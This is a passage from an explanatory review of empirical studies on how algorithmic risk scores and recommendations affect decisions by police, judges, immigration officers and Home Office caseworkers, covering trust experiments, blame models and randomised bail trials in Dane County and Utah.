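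Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.4 points more, on a scale from 1 to 7, when it matched their intuition. Even when it did not, their trust was well above the midpoint. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" advice that confirms what they think. The evidence that they follow it is indirect, because it comes from a finding that officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to act on it. By the paper's estimates, 0.4 points of extra trust would raise the odds of following the advice by only about 10 per cent.

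The published analysis left out a group of officers who had received no recommendation. Their choices are needed to calculate A0, the agreement rate when officials can't see the output, so the published results can't show how much the advice influenced anyone. Selten (2021), a master's thesis on the same experiment, included this group. Across the three scenarios, advice that matched officers' intuition made them significantly more likely to choose the recommended place, while advice that contradicted it had no significant effect.

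The stabbing scenario was an exception, because contrary advice moved some officers even though intuition was strong. Only 8 per cent of the officers without advice chose the less intuitive place, but significantly more did so when the system recommended it without an explanation. Each group had about 24 officers, so 8 per cent is about two people, and neither this result nor the overall pattern deserves much confidence. In the burglary scenario, officers without advice split evenly between the two places, so the system had hardly any shared intuition to confirm.

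Selten and colleagues interpret the pattern as confirmation bias, but it may be reasonable. If a new system tells an experienced officer that robbers will avoid the motorway, and she expects the opposite, she learns something about the system as well as about the robbers, and has some reason to trust the system less. Whether this is a bias depends on how good her intuition is, which could not be checked because the scenarios had no correct answer.

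Officials who accept only advice that fits their existing views keep their independent judgement and can resist a faulty system. But they won't catch errors they share with the system, and an accurate system won't correct their mistakes.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers have found much more trust in algorithms. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports a series of experiments, and *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) repeats the approach with 1,019 people who had worked in American policing or law. The 2025 study is the most recent of these tests on professionals, although its data come from October and November 2022. Most respondents were police, paralegals, lawyers or law students. Fewer than 3 per cent, or about 29 people, had been judges.

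In the 2025 paper's first experiment, respondents read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and estimated each defendant's chance of committing another felony within two years. They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. Everyone saw the same number, but respondents were told at random that it came from a survey of 286 people like themselves, from a judge with more than ten years' experience, or from an algorithm built on thousands of past cases.

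The researchers measured the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a respondent starts at 40 per cent, sees advice of 60 per cent and moves to 45 per cent, the weight on the advice is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the respondent ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the respondent adopted it completely.

Respondents gave the judge about 12 per cent more weight than the survey, and the algorithm about 6 per cent more than the judge. The gap between the algorithm and the judge was also about 6 per cent in the earlier experiment on a national sample. On a second measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, professionals were only about one point closer to the algorithm than to the judge, and the difference was not significant. Whatever the source of the advice, 79 per cent of the professionals gave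 it less than half the weight and relied more on their own estimate.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked respondents to explain their answers, and people's opinions of algorithms did not reliably indicate how much they relied on the one in the study. One respondent changed every estimate to match the algorithm's, then wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors." Another called algorithms good but gave this one no weight. An agency that asks its staff whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how much they use it.

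The preference for algorithmic advice disappeared in another experiment, where the advice was about punishment. A defendant with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to a conspiracy to transport cocaine. Sentencing guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended 2. Respondents stayed closer to this advice when it came from a prosecutor or probation officer than when it came from an algorithm or an experienced judge. Perhaps people trust computers to make forecasts but not to decide what someone deserves, or perhaps leniency is more persuasive from a prosecutor, who normally asks for a harsher sentence. Either way, officials who defer to an algorithm's prediction won't necessarily defer to its recommendation.

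### Which considerations count

All the routes so far change what an official believes about the case. A score might instead change how much the official cares about risk. Suppose a judge detains a defendant when w × r is greater than c, where r is her estimate of the risk, w is the weight she gives to risk and c is the harm that detention would do. If r = 0.3, w = 1 and c = 0.4, she releases the defendant. If a year of reading risk scores raises w to 1.5, w × r becomes 0.45 and she detains the same defendant, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

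In a 2021 experiment with lay participants, Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk assessment gave more weight to risk, even though nobody had decided that it should matter more. In bail cases, they became more sensitive to increases in risk. In decisions about government loans, they became more reluctant to take risks at all. More accurate predictions could therefore still lead to worse decisions if a policy is supposed to balance risk against other goals.

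Experiments in which participants only make a forecast, like the one with the Broward County profiles, can't detect this effect because the participants have nothing to weigh the risk against.

How much this matters depends on what judges consider without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also cite Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the current charge is serious. If judges already rely mostly on one cue, a risk score might improve on it. But a judge who used to consider the defendant's job and children could lose something valuable by relying on a score instead.

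### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different control groups. Green and Chen compared people who saw a score with people who didn't, which measures the score's influence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with human experts, which measures any extra deference to computers. If, for example, 3 per cent of the citizens in the school experiment would have dismissed the low-scoring teacher without scores, the scores would have raised that figure by 8 points, to about 11 per cent, even though the extra deference to the algorithm was close to zero.

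How an experiment describes the human alternative to the algorithm also matters. The Dutch consultants and the Dutch algorithm had the same stated accuracy, but the American experiment compared a single judge with an algorithm based on "thousands of past defendant records". Someone who thinks thousands of cases are better evidence than one person's career might sensibly give the algorithm more weight without being biased in favour of computers. The 6 per cent difference is small enough that this could explain all of it.

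The American respondents also had no evidence against the advice except their own first guess, whereas the Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score. The American result is therefore about ordinary reliance on advice, and it is consistent with the Dutch finding that most people override a score when they can see a good reason to.

Some experiments used lay people and others used professionals, but the American results don't suggest that training explains the remaining differences. The national sample and the professionals gave the algorithm almost the same lead over the judge. Dutch citizens and civil servants did differ, but the scandal came between the two surveys. Officials' expertise may well matter in real cases, where they know things that aren't in the file, but they have little chance to use it in a survey that gives everyone the same three or four facts.

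All of these people were using an unfamiliar tool for a few minutes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials could become more deferential as they gain experience with systems that perform well, as seems to have happened in aviation. Selten and colleagues also call for research on repeated use. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges followed algorithmic recommendations less over time.

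Courts differ from cockpits because judges see mistaken releases much more easily than mistaken detentions. If people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err, judges will probably come to distrust low scores while still trusting high ones. A tool that a legislature adopted to reduce detention could then lose its influence on release decisions first. The Dutch experiments and the 2025 American ones didn't test this, because participants never saw the outcomes of the cases they had decided. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did tell some participants that their algorithm was highly accurate, but a proper test would show people only the mistakes that judges normally see.

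## How do outputs change the cost of disagreeing?

An output can change an official's decision without changing their view of the case, because it can change what happens to them if the decision goes wrong. If a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain and the defendant then robs someone, the judge has more to explain than if there had been no recommendation. Disagreeing can also require extra paperwork or lead a supervisor to reverse the decision.

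### Who gets blamed for a mistake?

Voters may punish judges only for mistaken releases, because these are easier to see than mistaken detentions. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) call this a common belief and add that 29 American states elect their trial judges.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will offend if released, V what such a visible error would cost her, and D what detaining the defendant would cost her, including any discomfort she feels about it. She releases the defendant when:

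p × V < D

Suppose V is 4 and D is 1. The judge then releases anyone whose risk is below 1/4, or 25 per cent. If a recommendation to release takes some of the blame off her and lowers V to 2.5, the cut-off rises to 1/2.5, or 40 per cent. She now releases a defendant with a 30 per cent risk, whom she would have jailed before, although her prediction is the same. If ignoring a recommendation to detain would raise V from 4 to 5, the cut-off falls to 20 per cent.

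A recommendation that reduces blame can free a judge to act on her own view. If she already thinks a defendant should be released and hesitates only because she fears bad publicity, a recommendation to release him makes it easier for her to do so. Stevenson and Doleac write that risk scores could in theory give lenient judges "political cover". But a recommendation constrains a judge who detains someone because she is afraid to contradict it.

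Albright uses a version of this model that includes money bail, which some defendants can pay. She assumes that nobody blames the judge if a defendant pays and then offends, because the judge was visibly strict. If half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, the expected cost of setting it is 0.5 instead of 1, and the judge in the first example will release defendants without money bail only when the risk is below 12.5 per cent.

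People do cite risk scores when they argue about blame. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of letting someone go after a computer has labelled them high risk. But anecdotes can't show how many decisions the fear of blame changes.

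### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky offers a better test because its 2011 law added a recommendation for defendants who scored below 14 but left the scoring unchanged. Albright reasons that if recommendations only inform judges about risk, the law should have had no effect, because judges already had access to the risk levels. If recommendations also reduce the consequences judges face for mistakes, lenient decisions (release without money bail) should have become more common for defendants who scored below 14.

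She studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions by district judges between March 2011 and June 2013. The law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so she left out the offences that this change affected.

Her simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision, an increase of about half from the rate of 31 per cent before the law. Lenient decisions increased at every score from 0 to 13, by 14.8 percentage points for defendants who scored 0 and 10.1 for those who scored 13.

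The increase at the bottom of the scale does not quite fit the simple model, in which a judge changes her decision only for defendants whose risk lies between her old cut-off and her new one. But judges have different cut-offs, and before the law they had set money bail for about 40 per cent of the defendants who scored 0, so many judges had room to become more lenient.

Albright's second method compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Those with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk, but after the law only those with 13 had a recommendation. Lenient decisions were 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the recommendation, because defendants below the cut-off were also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had a prior felony conviction (about 40 per cent, against 60 per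 cent).

Both of these differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Albright therefore subtracts the old gap from the new one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities, and gets 6.2 percentage points. Judges made lenient decisions for 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points, so a rise of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

The law also required that judges be told the risk level. If some judges were hearing it for the first time, part of the 6.2 points may come from the label rather than the recommendation. To estimate how many judges had already been hearing the level before the law, Albright looked at the boundary between risk scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same.

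| Boundary | What differs across it after the law | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 points | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 13 and 14 points | Label, felony record and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If all judges respond to the label in the same way, the smaller gap before the law means that they had been hearing it in 7.9/9.9, or 80 per cent, of cases. In the other 20 per cent, the label was new. Its largest possible effect at the upper boundary is 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, which assumes that felony records had no effect on judges at all. Albright can then calculate a lower bound for the effect of the recommendation:

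6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 = 4.6 points

The recommendation therefore increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 per cent. These estimates are from the April 2025 version of the paper; earlier versions gave 40 or 50 per cent.

The range is less precise than it looks because it is calculated as if the 80 per cent were exact. The 2-point difference behind that figure is not statistically significant, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. If judges had been hearing the risk levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower bound at about zero. But that bound would still be right only if judges had ignored felony convictions, which is hard to believe.

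Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored 0. The label should hardly matter for this group, because a judge can see without a checklist that someone with no criminal record and a minor charge is low risk. Lenient decisions for the group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

### Was it blame?

The recommendation almost certainly changed decisions in Kentucky, but it is less clear that it did so by reducing blame. Albright's results count against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges about risk, but they don't distinguish blame from other explanations. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, whose wishes they thought they should respect. Others may have found it easier to agree than to think of a reason for disagreeing.

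Albright cites a theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) in which a recommendation may directly change a decision-maker's preferences as well as their beliefs. In such a model, a recommendation can also bring decisions closer to what its designer wants when the designer and the official disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Kentucky's legislature apparently disagreed with the state's judges in this way, since its recommendation went far beyond their existing practice.

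Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation to do so about two-thirds of the time. Having to give a brief reason doesn't seem to have deterred many judges.

The number of people released from jail changed less than the number of lenient decisions. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Some of the gap between this small rise and Albright's estimate presumably comes from defendants who would have paid money bail and gone home anyway. The later fall doesn't contradict her estimate, because she compares defendants with and without a recommendation, and something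 else may have reduced release for everyone. But the law did not produce a lasting increase in releases.

### Elections and interviews

If blame matters to judges, we would expect them to treat recommendations differently when blame could do them more harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little.

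The model predicts this pattern. If the approaching election raises V from 5 to 8, the cut-off for release falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent, and it rises again afterwards. The pattern is also hard to explain as learning, since judges would have no reason to forget after polling day what they had learned about a tool. However, a judge who wants to look tough might detain the same high-risk defendants without a recommendation. Albright cites an earlier paper by the same economists, in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of blame clearly affects bail decisions, but it is harder to say how much a recommendation adds to that fear.

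Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, interviewed judges and other criminal justice officials in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, which uses COMPAS. The researchers expected officials to say that the scores protected them from blame, but nobody mentioned this. The officials talked about uncertainty instead, and one compared deciding without a score to throwing a dart at a board.

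Hartmann and Wenzelburger acknowledge that the interviewees may not have wanted to admit to avoiding blame. But one official valued being able to decide "with a clear conscience" after using all the available information. The official may have wanted to make good decisions, but having used all the information is also a defence prepared in advance, even if only against self-blame.

Another interviewee said prosecutors had been reluctant to defer felony charges for first-time marijuana dealing because they couldn't tell who the serious dealers were, but became willing when COMPAS rated a defendant low risk. The prosecutors may have learned something from the score, or they may have wanted something to point to if the defendant offended again. They would have acted the same way in either case, so the interviews can't establish which it was.

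The interviews do show that it is now harder to go without a score. When lawyers in Eau Claire bring a proposed sentence to court, the judge first asks whether there is a COMPAS assessment, a question nobody asked before the county adopted the tool. If there isn't one, the lawyers need to have a reason ready.

### Removing the recommendation to release

Immigration officers in the United States have less protection than judges when they disagree with a recommendation, because they answer to supervisors. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool for detention decisions since 2012, with the stated aim of making them more objective, efficient and accurate, according to *The Human Factor*. Until 5 June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. ICE then removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool began to recommend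 detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after this change. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent.

Hausman found that before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. A recommendation to release was therefore not binding, but it made release easier for an officer who was inclined to grant it. Once the tool stopped recommending release, an officer who wanted to release someone usually had to override it. Officers did this slightly more often than before, and supervisors then overruled more of their decisions to release.

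Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never override recommendations to detain, and he suggests that the pattern may reflect the officers' lack of independence. In one criminal court study he cites, judges overrode more than half of such recommendations. An officer who expects her supervisor to reverse her may decide that releasing someone isn't worth the trouble, even if she is sure the tool is wrong.

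The ICE study is weaker evidence than the Kentucky study about the effect of recommendations alone. ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time as its recommendations, and Hausman can't separate the two effects. Officers may also have been obeying what they understood as an order from management, delivered through the software, to detain more people. Hausman describes the change as a policy decision that ICE carried out through its software, and suggests that agencies should make such changes openly.

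### Reasons for rejecting, but not for accepting

An agency can also design a form that makes disagreeing harder. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for enforcement action, such as preparing to remove them from the country or detaining them when they report to an immigration centre. It applies fixed rules and does not use machine learning.

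The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals for the tool through freedom of information requests. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to Britain's data protection regulator, says that a caseworker can accept a recommendation without explanation but must choose a reason from a menu to reject one. In the version for removals, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update other Home Office databases so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. That version gives her 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection.

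Privacy International argues that these "design nudges" encourage officials to rubber-stamp recommendations, especially when the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog. It made the same argument in October 2024 in *Automating the hostile environment*.

Choosing from a menu takes seconds, but even a small cost can matter when a caseworker is unsure. Let q be her estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one would each cost her 1, and that k is the extra effort of rejecting. She rejects when:

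q > (1 − q) + k

If k is 0, she rejects a recommendation whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If k is 0.2, she rejects it only when she thinks it is more than 60 per cent likely to be wrong, so she accepts some recommendations she thinks are probably wrong. The effect is greater if she has little at stake. If her own loss from each mistake is only 0.5, because other people bear most of the harm, the cut-off rises to 70 per cent. A rule that required equally burdensome reasons for every decision would add k to accepting as well as rejecting, and the cut-off would return to 50 per cent.

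The different time limits are weaker evidence for Privacy International's case. They are bad for a migrant whose caseworker realises after a week that she should not have accepted the recommendation. But they make a rejection easier to undo than an acceptance, so a hesitant caseworker might prefer to reject the recommendation.

The Home Office has a good reason to ask staff why they reject recommendations. According to its training materials, the answers help staff find faults in the rules and the data. An agency usually learns more about such faults from a rejected recommendation than from an accepted one.

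The Home Office defended the tool more broadly in a dispute over one of the information requests. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that IPIC provides only recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. It also said that staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system before it happens. If so, accepting involves some work too, and k is smaller than it appears from the form alone. The ICO accepted this account in November 2024, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents, and the complaint about the tool itself came nine months later.

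Neither side's evidence shows how much the design changes decisions. Privacy International points to the Home Office's evaluation, which noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. Caseworkers may have accepted more recommendations because the recommendations were better, or because caseworkers checked them less. The same evaluation found that staff chose the reason "not listed" disproportionately often. The menu may have lacked the right options, or staff may have treated the question as a formality. If they did treat it as a formality, the question would not deter them much from disagreeing or tell the Home Office much about its rules.

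Paperwork can also improve decisions, depending on which choice requires it. Hausman cites Mummolo's research on the New York City Police Department, which began to require more documentation for street stops. Officers then made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches found contraband. The extra work discouraged officers from stopping people, whereas IPIC's menu adds work when a caseworker decides that enforcement action is not appropriate.

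Checks by colleagues can be lopsided in the same way. Privacy International's complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which recommended whether a migrant on immigration bail should keep a GPS ankle tag or move to a handheld tracking device. The training materials suggest that a quality check would produce only a feedback report if a caseworker kept someone on the tag, but could send the case back for her to change if she approved the handheld device. A caseworker who wanted to avoid rework therefore had a reason to leave the tag on.

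The Home Office says it used the tool in every case between May and August 2023. Officials carried out 1,768 reviews in that period and ended electronic monitoring altogether in about 16 of them (0.9 per cent), an outcome the tool could not recommend. They rarely went beyond the two choices it gave them, though the figure doesn't show how many people they would have released from monitoring without it. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved time. Privacy International doubts that it stopped, because a Home Office letter from May 2024 refers to an automated recommendation in a tagging case.

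Privacy International filed the complaint on 18 August 2025 and asked the regulator to stop the Home Office from using the two tools or to make it comply with data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported an investigation by the regulator, which does not appear to have published a decision since. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still listed IPIC among the tools the immigration system was testing or using.

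## How much do risk scores change judges' decisions?

The best evidence comes from two trials that randomized whether judges saw the PSA. In both, judges agreed with its recommendation about six percentage points more often when they saw it. Studies of other instruments also find that scores and recommendations change some decisions, although the effect sometimes wears off. Researchers have had much more trouble finding any effect on crime or missed court dates.

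### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in real court decisions ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that clerks calculated the score, called the PSA, for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A court employee assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors couldn't choose which cases got a printout.

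The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets defendants go home if they sign a promise to return. Unlike the judges in Utah, this judge held a hearing. The defence sometimes described the defendant's job and family, and the prosecution sometimes added details about the arrest.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when the PSA was hidden and 75.5 per cent when it was shown. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. By the formula given earlier for agreement rates, showing the judge the PSA reduced disagreements by a net figure of about 19 per cent.

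The share of defendants who got a signature bond hardly changed, at 75 per cent without the PSA and 74 per cent with it, because the PSA moved decisions in both directions. When it recommended cash bail, signature bonds fell from 57 to 48 per cent. When it recommended a signature bond, they rose from 85 to 89 per cent, although chance could explain this smaller change. Imai, Jiang and colleagues studied the same first year of cases and reported "little overall impact" on decisions. They also found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men it rated as risky, but only about 400 of the defendants were women.

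The final results show a larger change for one group. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report what happened to defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity:

| Decision for defendants with a score of 5 | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
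| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

For these defendants, the PSA reduced the chance of a signature bond by 13 percentage points, or more than a fifth. Griffin and colleagues give this as an example and describe the changes overall as modest, so 13 points shouldn't be taken as the average effect.

Some of the effect may also have come through the lawyers, because the prosecution and defence had access to the PSA whenever the judge received it. A prosecutor who saw a score of 5 could have asked for bail more confidently, and the judge might have been responding to the prosecutor. The trial measures the overall effect of bringing the PSA into the courtroom, which is useful to a county deciding whether to adopt it, but doesn't isolate the effect of the judge reading the score.

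### Why didn't outcomes change?

The changed decisions had no detectable effect on what defendants did next. In the final results, 28 per cent of defendants were rearrested in cases with the PSA and 27 per cent in cases without it. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant differences in violent rearrests, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

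They give two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA predicts poorly in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only a little more often than those with low scores.

The other explanation is that bail itself has little effect on behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave after one bail decision, such as a signature bond, but not after another, such as low cash bail. If this is right, even a perfect risk score could have prevented very little crime by changing bail decisions.

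High-scoring defendants get cash bail more often. If bail kept them out of trouble, the PSA would seem to predict badly because judges were responding to the risks it identified. But if bail changes almost nobody's behaviour, it can't explain why high and low scorers behaved so similarly, which makes it more believable that the PSA does predict badly.

Any effect of the PSA on defendants' behaviour would be hard to detect. If the PSA changed one decision in ten and 5 per cent of the defendants concerned responded to the change, it would alter the behaviour of 5 defendants in a thousand, some for the better and some for the worse. With the 1,891 cases in the interim data, chance alone could produce a difference of about 40 in a thousand. The full trial had more cases, but probably not enough to detect an effect this small.

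It is more surprising that time in jail didn't change, since bail affects it directly. This may be because some defendants became more likely to get cash bail while others became less likely, and because most of the extra bail for those with a score of 5 was $500 or less, which some of them could presumably pay.

### Harsher judges in Utah

The Utah trial, which Imai and colleagues published in June 2026, covers 9,855 first arrests in four counties, making it about five times as large as the interim Dane County data. Judges saw the PSA for a randomly chosen subset of defendants. Their paper files contained the charges, a police officer's sworn account of one or two paragraphs, and the results of any record search the judge chose to make.

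The table divides the cases by what the PSA recommended and what the judge did. "Release" means release without cash bail, but some of these defendants stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold. The fourth row and the three rates at the bottom are calculated from the published figures.

| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
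| PSA recommended release, judge did not | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| PSA did not recommend release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| PSA did not recommend release, judge did not release | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| **Release rate where the PSA recommended release** | **20%** | **28%** |
| **Release rate where it did not** | **15%** | **16%** |
| **Agreement rate** | **42%** | **48%** |

Where the PSA recommended release, showing it to the judge raised the release rate from 20 to 28 per cent, an increase far too large to be due to chance in a trial of this size. Showing it hardly changed the rate where it did not recommend release.

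The PSA left the overall release rate unchanged in Dane County but raised it in Utah, from 18 per cent without the PSA to 24 per cent with it. The results differed because Utah's judges had been much stricter than the PSA, which recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants. When a Utah judge and the PSA disagreed, the judge was harsher nine times out of ten, so a judge who moved towards the recommendation nearly always became more lenient. In Dane County, the PSA was harsher than the judge in about two-thirds of disagreements.

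This also explains why Utah's judges didn't become stricter with the remaining defendants. They were already refusing to release 85 per cent of them, so the PSA could do little more than confirm what they were doing.

Utah's judges, who had only a thin paper file, did not appear to rely on the PSA more than Dane County's judges, who had heard from both sides. The PSA raised agreement with its recommendations by 6 percentage points in Utah, almost the same as in Dane County. Utah's judges disagreed with the recommendations far more often to begin with, so this removed only about 10 per cent of the disagreement. Even when they could see a recommendation to release, they rejected it 72 per cent of the time. Still, the two places differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that hearings don't matter.

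The extra releases did not clearly increase crime. About 16 per cent of all defendants were rearrested within two years when the PSA was hidden and about 17 per cent when it was shown, a difference that chance could easily produce. These figures combine the rearrest rates that Imai and colleagues give for each group in the table.

Both trials could understate the PSA's influence, because the same judges decided cases with and without it and may have started to reason as it does even when they didn't see it. A trial that assigned whole courthouses to use the PSA or not would avoid this problem, but it would need many courthouses.

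### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges might be less willing to let a score influence a prison sentence than a bail decision, which is quick and provisional. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied this in Virginia, which had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders in the 1990s. To free up prison beds, the state wanted to divert a quarter of non-violent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score to pick them out. If a drug, theft or fraud offender scored below a cut-off, the sentencing worksheet had a tick in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which judges were free to ignore.

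Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and got sentences that were about 23 per cent shorter. In the *Online Appendix* (2023) to a later version, they put the difference at about 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of nearly 11 months. (Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence agreed in advance, so some of this response is really the prosecutors'.)

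Virginia's recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44 per cent of cases. The overall rate of incarceration did not change, because sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. Virginia had meant the score only as a reason for leniency, but judges seem to have sentenced offenders more harshly when the recommendation box was left empty.

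Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. Offenders just above the first cut-off got longer sentences than those just below it. Yet after the state introduced the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about a quarter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from criticism when they were lenient, and several judges told them this. The result comes from few cases, but it suggests that legislators can't predict a tool's effect from its instructions.

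Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that shifting prison time towards higher-risk offenders reduced crime, although in theory it should. In their 2019 paper, reconvictions within three years rose by about one percentage point. Their later estimates are similar, and some could be due to chance.

One reason is that judges didn't want to do what the score implied. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added only 9. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Among offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the ordinary guidelines, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison.

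The score still raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, it rose by 15 points if judges followed every recommendation. Judges therefore used their discretion to prevent most of that increase, apparently because they disagreed with the policy rather than because they misjudged the risk.

The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built with more data reached only 0.59. They point out that prediction was hard because the tool covered only people convicted of similar, fairly minor felonies.

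### Effects that fade

Virginia's judges appeared to use the score less as time went on. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which only half of the state's judges said they always or almost always considered it. One judge compared using it to going to psychics.

In Texas, the effect of a risk score disappeared much faster. On 14 January 2013, Travis County began scoring most people booked into its jail. Pretrial officers interviewed each defendant and added up points for six factors, such as age, employment and previous missed court dates. If they decided to recommend release, they sent the recommendation to a judge. Nobody had publicly announced the starting date, so people booked just before it should have been much like those booked just after.

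Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) compared these two groups in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*. Release without money bail rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither change lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there was suggestive evidence that non-violent crime did.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) reported increases in release of 4.5 to 7.5 per cent and suggested that risk scores could save money by reducing detention. Because the effect lasted only two months, a county that expected lasting savings would have been disappointed. They also cite a survey in which 55 per cent of Texas pretrial judges said the lack of validated risk tools was a barrier to informed decisions, so judges may stop paying attention to a tool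 even if they sincerely wanted it.

Neither study shows why the effect faded. If Travis County's judges had learned from the scores that certain kinds of defendants were safe to release, they should have kept releasing them. It seems more likely that the launch drew the judges' attention to the scores for a while, and then they returned to their old habits. Kentucky's release rate also fell back after its 2011 law, perhaps for other reasons.

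The effect of risk scores on judges' decisions may not always fade. The Dane County trial ran for about two and a half years, and its final results still show changed decisions. However, these results are averages over the whole period, so the effect could have declined during the trial.

### "At most modest effects"

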